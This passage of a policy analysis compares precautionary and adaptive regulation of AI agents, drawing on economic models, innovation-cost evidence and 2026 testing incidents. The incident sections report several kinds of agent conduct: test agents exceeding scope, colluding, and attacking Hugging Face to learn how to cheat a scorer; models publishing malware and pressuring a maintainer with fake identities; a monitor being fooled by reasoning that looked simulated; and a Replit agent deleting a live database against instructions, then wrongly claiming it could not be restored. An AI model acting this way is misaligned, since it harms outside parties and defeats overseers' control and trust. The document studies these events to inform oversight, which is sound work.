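No single row describes all agents. Everyday errors in office work mostly fit the assumptions about learning by doing. Waiting, for example, would not have revealed how Anthropic's vending-machine agent would fail in a new office. Gans argues more generally that laboratory tests work when the thing being tested behaves the same way outside, but work badly when the result depends on how people respond. Suppliers, fraudsters and hurried managers all respond to an invoice agent. Most of its errors are also recoverable, so the case for limited deployment is strong. Because the first few thousand payments provide the most information, the trial that Guerreiro and colleagues propose suits such an agent better than immediate use everywhere.

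For the worst dangers, Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to hold back is more convincing than Gans's argument for speed. If an agent copied itself onto thousands of machines, the evidence of harm would arrive with the harm itself, too late for society to withdraw the agent. Gans assumes that one period of harm is acceptable in exchange for the information, which may not be true here. But learning in the laboratory can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

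Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the danger is a fixed property that will show up sooner or later, so each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. This assumption fits advanced agents poorly because AI models change so fast. If their capabilities double every few months, a year without a disaster is good evidence about last year's models but much weaker evidence about this year's. An agent that hides its tendencies would also produce years without disasters. The calculation that cut the chance of danger from 20 to 8 per cent in ten years would then put that chance far too low.

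Waiting helps only if researchers use the time to run tests and study incidents, although in Acemoglu and Lensman's model the passage of time is enough. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan (a different economist from Joshua Gans) models safety research as steadily reducing the danger of each new level of capability. Without that research, slowing down can increase the total risk, because society spends longer at each dangerous level and is no better prepared for the next.

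The chance of being unable to withdraw, η, is partly a choice, although all four models take the possibility of withdrawal as given. A company that keeps some of its clerks has a lower η than one that dismisses them all. In the worked example, the company should refuse agents if η is 0.2 and adopt them if it is 0.1. A rule that made companies keep a tested alternative could therefore make adoption the better choice, even if nobody learned anything new about the agents. Keeping an idle alternative is expensive, but compliance would be easier to check than a claim that an agent is safe.

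Scale can mean how much authority an agent has, as well as how many users it has. A cap on the size of an agent's payments would be a form of staged permission. It would let many companies learn from common errors while keeping the most damaging ones rare.

### What happens when there are rivals?

None of the four models includes a rival who speeds up when someone else slows down. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner who waits a year loses a year's extra output, but a laboratory that waits may also lose its lead.

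In Gan's model, three labs divide their computing power among research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs compete, they finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with about a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe. Most of the gap comes from competition for commercial leadership. A lab that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

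The inputs, including the 18 months and the 75 per cent, are assumptions from a published scenario, so the results cannot be used as forecasts. Gan also fits the strength of competition so that the labs choose the assumed pace. The model is more useful for comparing policies. In the model, making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 per cent, far less than a common limit on speed would. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

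Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose AI capabilities can outpace safety research. A disaster would end both firms' profits. Both race when the risk is low, but in equilibrium both hold back when it is high, because each would rather keep its present profits than risk them for a larger lead. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on the firms' expectations. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, since it can then build a lead before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

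In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model that competition between two states, each of which chooses whether to pause or race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work). If both states consider losing control of such a system bad enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they consider it somewhat less bad, each would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same. If they are nearly level and the winner's advantage is large, both race. A state that is well ahead may prefer to pause while the one behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for a stable pause look limited at present, though they think growing concern about AI is making them more likely. They assume that a government either pauses completely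 or accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, which leaves out the slower pace that most current proposals recommend.

These models support limits that bind every competitor at once, and they explain why a national cap on building frontier AI might achieve little on its own. They are less relevant to limits on what invoice agents may pay, because those limits give no rival a decisive lead. Governments may still use competition as an excuse to avoid regulating. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that describing AI as an arms race leads governments to postpone or weaken concrete limits while still praising responsible AI.

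### Regulators who see little

The planner in these models wants what is best for society and learns all it can from the evidence. Real regulators face other pressures. Lancieri's *AI regulation* describes international competition over AI rules in which countries and companies act strategically to protect their own interests. Even a regulator free of such pressure may not receive the evidence.

In Gans's example, with a 40 per cent chance that agents are harmful, adopting them everywhere lost 0.2 in the first period and gained 0.54 in the second, because society was certain to discover any harm. Suppose instead that companies conceal some of the harm, so the regulator may not discover it. If the regulator hears nothing, it lets the agents continue, and some of them are harmful. Adoption then breaks even only if the regulator has at least a 53 per cent chance of discovering the harm. Below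 that level, society should refuse the agents, even though their benefits and dangers haven't changed.

A regulator that treats a lack of bad news as good news will also grow more confident each year, even if the news is missing because nobody had to report it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit offers some protection against this, because it allows for the firm knowing more than the regulator. But a regulator that mistakes missing reports for good results will still raise the cap too soon. The regulator must also be able to see how widely firms are using the technology and to stop them at the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

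For office agents, all three are hard, because regulators don't see what access companies give their agents or most of the errors the agents make. Letting companies deploy agents first and correcting the rules later is therefore reasonable only where companies must report both. Without such a duty, regulators have to wait to learn what companies already know from deployment.

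## What does each approach cost in innovation?

In economists' models of adoption, a restriction deprives society of the extra output that a better technology would have produced in the meantime. Real rules delay products too, but they can also make firms spend money on compliance, discourage some firms from building a product at all, and favour large companies over small ones. Precautionary and adaptive rules can each have all four effects. The table shows how, for a start-up that wants to sell an invoice agent.

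| Cost | Under precautionary rules | Under adaptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay** | The start-up cannot sell the agent until it has finished the tests or has a licence. | It can sell at once, but must wait for each increase in the agent's payment limit. |
| **Compliance expense** | It pays for evidence of safety before it has any income. | It pays for logs and error reports for as long as it sells the agent, and for changes whenever the rules change. |
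| **Products never attempted** | Investors avoid an agent that may never get a licence. | Investors hesitate because next year's rules may make the agent unprofitable. |
| **Advantage to large firms** | A large rival spreads the cost over more customers and knows the regulator. | A large rival can afford staff to follow every revision. |

The evidence on agents themselves is limited. Most measurements come from medical devices, phone apps and financial start-ups, and the few studies of the EU's AI Act mostly cover years before its main duties applied.

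### Medical devices and the cost of going first

The US Food and Drug Administration must approve the riskiest medical devices before companies can sell them. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to bring out a new kind of device spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer in the approval process than the companies that followed. Stern roughly estimates that such a delay adds at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

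Stern found that approval times for new medical devices had little to do with how novel the technology was. According to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, approval times for nine kinds of device fell by about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months, after the FDA published guidelines on what an application should contain and how the agency would assess it. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come from unclear requirements. The first applicant has to clarify them and its competitors benefit, which may be why small firms were less likely to go first. However, data on approval times exclude devices that companies never submitted.

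*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares types of medical device for which the FDA relaxed its rules with similar types for which it did not. After a move from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by 140 to 315 per cent relative to the comparison groups. Entry by firms new to the industry rose by 600 per cent, and the largest gains in innovation came from smaller, less experienced firms. The cost of approval helps to explain these increases. In a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms, the strictest route cost $75 million on average and the middle one $24 million.

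Serious injuries and malfunctions did not rise significantly after these moves. They fell when the FDA moved devices from the middle class to the lowest, which generally requires no review before sale. According to Rogers, this was because manufacturers had more to fear from lawsuits after losing a legal defence that FDA clearance had given them, and because by then they understood how the devices failed. Relaxing the rules while companies are still learning how a device can fail may increase the risk.

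These results support starting with strict rules and loosening them later, provided the regulator does loosen them. The FDA took nearly ten years to reclassify soft contact lenses. Reclassification then led to a patent worth an estimated $930 million, so a review at a fixed date might have brought better lenses to market years sooner.

### Apps that nobody built

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) is an attempt to estimate how many apps the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prevented. The study covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, before and after the regulation took effect in May 2018. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 per cent.

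Few people used the apps that disappeared. The loss of new apps matters more, because developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, so a costly law deters them from building successful apps as well as failures. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, almost as much as the number of all new apps, so the law probably prevented many apps that people would have liked. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers will eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

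Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) offered another explanation for the disappearances, that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time. More than 116,000 apps vanished in a single day, over a month before the law took effect, which looks more like one company's clean-up than thousands of separate decisions. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect.

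Janßen and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no control group, because the law affected developers everywhere. In the year after it took effect, 42 per cent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 per cent of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU.

The Oxford criticism weakens the figure for disappearances more than the figure for new apps, which also fell by about half in Apple's store. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. Google's clean-up cannot explain those decisions. The law therefore probably prevented some apps, but the study cannot establish that it caused the whole fall.

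The GDPR does not require anyone to get permission before launching an app. Products are lost because of its general duties backed by fines, an approach that opponents of licensing usually prefer. Choosing supervision over prior approval therefore does not prevent such losses.

The GDPR also reduced American venture investment in the EU. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises a study of 97,717 venture capital deals, in which the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 per cent relative to deals in the United States. The decline was largest for data-related ventures and for those raising money for the first time. European investors did not significantly reduce their deals, and the decline in American-led deals shrank over time, so part of it may have come from unfamiliarity with the law.

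### What a sandbox did for financial start-ups

A regulatory sandbox can reduce this kind of uncertainty. Britain's FCA opened one in which financial start-ups test products on a limited number of customers, and a case officer guides them through the rules. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, compared firms that had entered with firms that would enter in a later round. Over the two years after entry, firms raised 15 per cent more capital, and their chance of raising any capital increased by half.

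Small and young firms benefited more, while firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law benefited less. Both findings suggest that the sandbox helped by making the rules clearer to founders and reassuring investors.

The FCA eventually accepted every firm in the comparison, which avoids the most obvious bias. But Cornelli and colleagues warn that entry is not random, and a firm may apply just when its product is ready to attract investors anyway. Some of the money might also have gone to competitors otherwise. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) does, however, find evidence of benefits beyond the participating firms.

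Sandboxes are also small. The FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants in its first five rounds, or about 25 firms each time. If thousands of companies wanted to sell agents, a place in a sandbox could become an advantage over competitors.

### Has regulation held back AI in Europe?

The research organisation GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. In the EU, 11 per cent were released later than in the United States or not at all, as were 7 per cent in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, but its data end before the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

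The most common legal obstacle was an older, general law. Delays became rarer over time, possibly because regulators clarified how that law applies to language models.

A late release is not always a loss. According to the policy institute CEPA, many European policymakers believe that companies delay products to make a political point. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports the consumer organisation BEUC's argument that a product is not safe enough to release if its maker can't guarantee that it is legal. This argument is too simple when the law is unclear, because even a careful company may be unable to give that guarantee.

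Medicine offers an example of the AI Act's possible effects. *The Need for Regulatory Certainty on Medical AI* (De Angelis, Sacchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenEvidence, which reports about 18 million clinical consultations a month, withdrew from the EU and the UK in April 2026, citing "regulatory uncertainty" over the Act. The Act is not British law, so uncertainty over it can't fully explain why the company also left the UK.

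The second example is a medical AI project called APPRISE, which stopped before a large trial. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare faces regulatory challenges* attributes this to the combined demands of EU rules on medical devices and AI. Permission for the trial required almost as much documentation as permission to sell the product. A rule of this kind prevents both the product and the trial that could have shown whether it was safe.

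Broader measures show no collapse in European AI research. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) compares AI patent applications in 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act, with the average for the previous five years. Applications rose by 98 per cent in the EU and 79 per cent in the United States. This is weak evidence about the Act, because much of the research behind those applications must have preceded the proposal, and the legal duties came years later. Patent counts also omit products that companies decided not to sell.

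Investors seem to have expected the Act to favour companies that already had experience in Europe. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), published by the International Monetary Fund, studied share prices around the April 2021 proposal. Companies gained more if they both had a deeper presence in the EU and were hiring faster for AI jobs, and the effect was stronger for those with previous compliance experience. However, share prices only measure investors' expectations, and start-ups don't have publicly traded shares.

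### The American case against early rules

In his testimony to Congress, Thierer argued that European regulation had "devastated" the continent's digital economy. His evidence was two newspaper articles, one of them on Europe's share of the technology industry. That share is small, but this does not show that regulation was the cause.

Tomić and Dragičević tested a related claim with data from 33 countries. They found that strict regulation explained only about 2 per cent of the gap between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of the economy. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding each explained far more. However, their index measures product regulation generally, so a law specific to AI could have a larger effect.

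Thierer has better evidence that American rules are multiplying. In September 2025 he counted more than 1,000 pending AI bills across the country, including over 130 in New York, and quoted three Democratic governors who were worried about conflicting state laws. Most bills never become law, but a small company that sells in every state still has to keep track of them. His claim that paperwork favours companies with resources fits what Stern and Rogers found for medical devices.

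The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2025) told the White House that prescriptive rules risk stifling AI before anyone knows what it can do. It wants agencies to clarify existing laws, allow experiments in real use, and write targeted rules only after gathering evidence. Its warning about stifling is a prediction, but it supports its complaint about existing rules with examples, such as aviation rules that assume a certified human pilot and an approval process that does not suit medical software that keeps learning. These examples show that old rules can block autonomous systems by accident, though they don't show how many products have been blocked. They are also a reason not to rely on existing law alone, since someone has to amend the rules that assume a human is in control.

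### Uncertain rules and the aftermath of accidents

Having no specific rules does not necessarily encourage investment. *Stuck in translation* reports that people working in digital health named both the lack of relevant regulation and the complexity of existing regulation as major obstacles. Large drug companies were especially reluctant to proceed without clear rules.

Slow decisions create uncertainty too. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* cites research on genetically modified crops that found businesses suspended further investment when decisions took longer than six years, but not when regulators acted consistently and on time.

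Frequent revision can also put firms that comply early at a disadvantage. A company that prepared its recruitment agent for the AI Act's original deadline of August 2026 paid for work that its rivals could put off until December 2027. Next time it may wait to see whether the deadline moves. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argued that postponing key parts of the Act would weaken the EU, whose rules often become global standards. An adaptive regulator can limit the harm to early compliers by announcing when it will review a rule and what evidence would lead it to change the rule.

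A permissive start can also lead to harsher restrictions after a serious accident. Cruise lost its California driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, though its competitor Waymo kept its own. Cruise then stopped driverless service across the United States and laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business. General Motors also cited growing competition and the cost of expansion, so the crash was not the only cause.

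Nuclear power shows how an accident can affect a whole industry. In 2010 Germany's parliament extended the working lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, the government reversed that decision, permanently closed eight reactors within months, and shut the last three in 2023. Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, but its reactors were no more dangerous than the year before.

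Supporters of precaution can cite such cases to argue that early safety rules protect an industry from a later backlash. That is plausible, but both industries already needed permits, and neither case is evidence that stricter permits would have prevented the accident.

A crackdown on agents could easily affect more than the company at fault, because many products run on the same few models. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for everyone to comply with a government order, so customers who had used them safely also lost access. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit Europe's access to frontier AI more than regulation does.

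### What carries over to agents

Companies develop and sell agents more like apps than like medical devices. A small team can build one cheaply on someone else's model, and nobody knows in advance which agents will succeed. Even a moderate fixed cost could therefore prevent many useful products. Suppose it costs $100,000 to prove that an invoice agent is safe. A firm with 10,000 customers could recover this by charging each $10, while a firm with 50 customers would have to charge $2,000.

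Delay may matter more for agents than for medical devices because AI improves so quickly. At the rate METR estimated, the length of task that models can complete would double twice during a 7.2-month wait. An agent that spent those months in review would reach customers able to complete tasks only about a quarter as long as the newest models could. If every update needed a new review, customers would always be using an old version, and security fixes would also be late.

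However, some rules are much cheaper to follow for agents because developers can alter them quickly. A software firm may be able to add a payment limit or a log in days, whereas a device manufacturer may have to redesign and retest its product. The firm could then lower the limit from $10,000 to $5,000 by changing a setting. FDA compliance costs are therefore a poor guide to the cost of limiting what agents may do, though a better guide to the cost of proving an agent safe before release. Investors may still worry that a lower limit will shrink the market, even if it costs almost nothing to program.

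A company can also withdraw an online agent from a country overnight, as OpenEvidence did, and restore it just as quickly once the rules become clear. Such a withdrawal is a less lasting loss than the apps that developers never built after the GDPR.

Rogers's evidence on safety is the hardest finding to apply to agents. The FDA relaxed its rules for devices that doctors and patients had used for years and whose common failures were already known. Agents have no comparable record, and each new model may fail in new ways, so a regulator cannot assume that dropping a pre-release test would leave users just as safe.

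## What do recent agent incidents show about safety under each approach?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against people or organisations outside the test. Most of the tests measured how well a model could carry out a cyberattack, so the testers had switched off some of the safeguards in the versions customers use. The incidents are a problem for both approaches, because supervision of products on the market did not cover them and they arose from the kind of testing that precautionary rules rely on.

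### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark that required each to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages anyway, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days.

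Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to fool. Agents often acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Most joined anyway, though some refused.

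Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped. OpenAI (2026) added in updates to its first disclosure that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

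Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. It had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff looked into an alert on 27 June and decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Engineers rebuilt the affected system and the tests resumed, but within days the agents were communicating again.

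OpenAI then withdrew the prototype behind most of the attack, paused some training and extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to all such tests of its most capable models. It had already been monitoring much of its training and internal coding this way, but not these tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring system would have issued an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

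The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact non-public information from their report. They examined how the agents behaved but not how the company handled the warnings, so the account of the missed signs comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Tests that reached real companies by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the findings. Anthropic's models had to retrieve a secret from a simulated network, and their instructions said they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left them connected to the internet, and they got into the systems of three real organisations.

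In the case with the most serious impact, a model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. A third model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

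The review also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but revised that view in a later assessment. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and varied the evidence that the systems were real. Stronger evidence did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

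Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions, set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, the test environment has no internet access. Testers must check that the task can be solved, tell the model which systems it may touch, and monitor each run live so they can end it.

Google disclosed a similar case on 18 September. Soares reports that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, using access it treated as within the scope of the exercise. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, a testing error at Meta gave a model internet access, and the model then exploited a weakness at another company.

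### The British test

Unlike the companies, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, to measure what a capable attacker could do. It tested seven models in 122 runs of a challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

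In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible to complete within bounds, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

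The behaviour began on 25 July. Three days later AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute admits that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Its testers must now justify such access, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

AISI's researchers later recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

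### Which rules would have covered these tests?

Approval before sale and monitoring after sale could both have worked perfectly and still missed these incidents. A regulator that approves products before sale would normally examine the version customers will use. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the conduct in its first three cases, so those models might have passed. OpenAI never meant to sell its prototype, so nobody would have applied for approval. Monitoring after sale covers what customers do with a product, and no customer was involved. How far the EU's AI Act applies to models in testing is also disputed.

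A law that requires more testing before release would also produce more tests like these, so it needs to set conditions on how the tests are run. The three best-documented cases give some idea of which conditions would help.

| Condition on testing | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No internet access, checked before each run** | Not enough, because the agents got around the block | Would probably have prevented all four incidents | Would have kept the agents away from outsiders |
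| **Only tasks that can be solved** | Would have removed a main cause | Might have helped where the model could not reach its intended target | Might have helped in some runs |
| **Live monitoring, with power to stop a run** | Would have given more than a day's warning | New live monitors reliably catch this behaviour | Could have caught the behaviour sooner |

Live monitoring is the only one of these conditions that would probably have made a large difference in all three cases. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring", though he is wary of legislating after every incident. Anthropic tried a different kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, but it missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Because monitoring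 can fail, a rule should require both a closed network and a live monitor.

The rule would also have to apply to anyone who runs a powerful model with reduced safeguards. Duties that apply only to companies placing a model on the market would not cover AISI, which sells nothing, or Anthropic's partner, which was a contractor.

A duty to warn other testers might have helped as well. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and had identified its first three incidents, including the one with Mythos 5, by the next day. AISI's agents began misbehaving on 25 July, mostly in runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. If developers had been required to alert everyone testing a model within a day of finding such behaviour, AISI would at least have had a reason to stop and check its own runs.

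### The report OpenAI did not file

An earlier incident became public only because outsiders investigated it. In May, OpenAI agents used RubyGems, a public library of software. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. Independent researchers publicly linked the episode to OpenAI in September. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site to reach the internet for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

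A European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The company had reported the attack on Hugging Face, but not another episode in which its agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says that OpenAI acknowledged the omission the day after researchers exposed it, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

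Euractiv describes the RubyGems report as required by EU rules, but adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Its definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). OpenAI could argue that a four-day freeze on new accounts is none of these. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that although the Hugging Face attack was reportable, future incidents may not be.

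A reporting threshold based on damage excludes the events that are most useful as warnings. If OpenAI had reported in May that its agents were reaching the internet without permission, the AI Office could have asked about its safeguards two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A better rule would require companies to report any action that an agent under test takes on a system outside the test, whatever the damage. Companies would find that easier to apply than deciding whether an incident is "serious", although regulators would have to sort through many trivial reports.

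Reporting requirements also do little unless developers are required to look for incidents. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August and so could not have reported it earlier. Any regime that relies on disclosure therefore needs some check that does not go through the developer, such as outside access to test records, whistleblower protection, or a way for victims like RubyGems to report directly. Adaptive regulation relies most on disclosure, but a licensing authority that relied on a developer's own test results would have the same problem.

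### Deleted databases and lost files

Failures in ordinary commercial use are less dramatic, and most of what the public knows about them comes from user complaints. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent when it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he restored it. Replit began separating test databases from live ones.

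The same month, a user trying out Google's Gemini command-line tool asked it to move some files into a new folder. The tool failed to create the folder, carried on as if it had succeeded, and overwrote the files one after another. Without a separate copy, that loss is permanent and much more serious than the *Washington Post* journalist's unapproved egg purchase.

Whether these mistakes could be reversed depended mostly on preparation. Lemkin's database had a backup, so its loss was only temporary. A company can also replace a stolen password, but it cannot make outsiders forget leaked customer records. Some of the test incidents therefore did irreversible harm, even if it was small. According to Anthropic's later assessment, one of its models downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

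Developers can also discover such failures by monitoring use closely. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that OpenAI gave to a limited number of its staff. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it learned. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes using AI models to detect a system's failures from how users respond to it. This should work well when an agent deletes a file, because the user soon notices, but poorly when it makes a duplicate payment that nobody has spotted.

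### What each school sees in the incidents

Supporters of precaution see the incidents as evidence that safeguards fail even at organisations with strong reasons and ample resources to make them work. OpenAI's staff saw warnings and let the tests continue, and Anthropic's audits missed the problem. AISI, whose job is to find dangerous behaviour, was relying on a volunteer to reject malicious code. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks similar behaviour at several companies suggests a stubborn problem, since the labs have enormous incentives to fix it and have not. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly "the last one we get".

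Supporters of adaptation can reply that the damage was limited and that the organisations changed their practices within weeks. OpenAI found that the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws on an earlier Anthropic model whose most worrying behaviour appeared only in monitored internal use. The paper concludes that testing before deployment is necessary but cannot be the main means of control, and that the emphasis should move towards staged deployment and live monitoring.

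The claim of quick correction is stronger than the claim of quick discovery.

| Incident | When the agents acted | When the organisation running them found out |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's fourth case** | January | August |
| **Anthropic's first three cases** | From April | 24 July |
| **OpenAI and Hugging Face** | 9–13 July | 19–20 July |
| **AISI** | 25–28 July | 28 July |

Anthropic took months to find its cases, and found them only because a competitor had disclosed one. Regulators can't revise a rule in response to an incident nobody has noticed, so these delays weaken the current argument for adaptive regulation. They are stronger evidence for compulsory monitoring, which supporters of either approach could accept, than for a ban.

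The incidents also reveal little about agents with ordinary jobs. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Nobody asks an invoice agent to hack, but it may also face a task it cannot complete, such as paying a supplier whose details are missing. Several of the test agents exceeded their limits most when they were stuck. A company can reduce that risk by giving the agent an acceptable way to stop and ask for help.

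### What a count of incidents cannot show

Incidents are hard to count. AISI's test could count as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor, treats break-ins at three organisations as a single item. The entry covers April to July, so it leaves out the January case.

Rates depend just as heavily on the conditions. Anthropic's first review found harmful conduct in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of AISI's test, or about one in five. Neither figure measures how often an agent would do harm in an office.

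Incident counts are least informative about rare catastrophes. To take invented numbers, suppose that agents make 10,000 small errors a year, costing $1,000 each, and that there is also a one in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion. The small errors cost $10 million a year. The disaster costs $100 million a year on average, ten times as much, yet there is a 99 per cent chance that it will not happen in the next ten years. By then a regulator would probably have 100,000 small errors on file and no disasters. A rule that halved the small errors would halve the count but reduce the expected damage by less than 5 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance of disaster, and a regulator cannot work it out from a long list of minor incidents.

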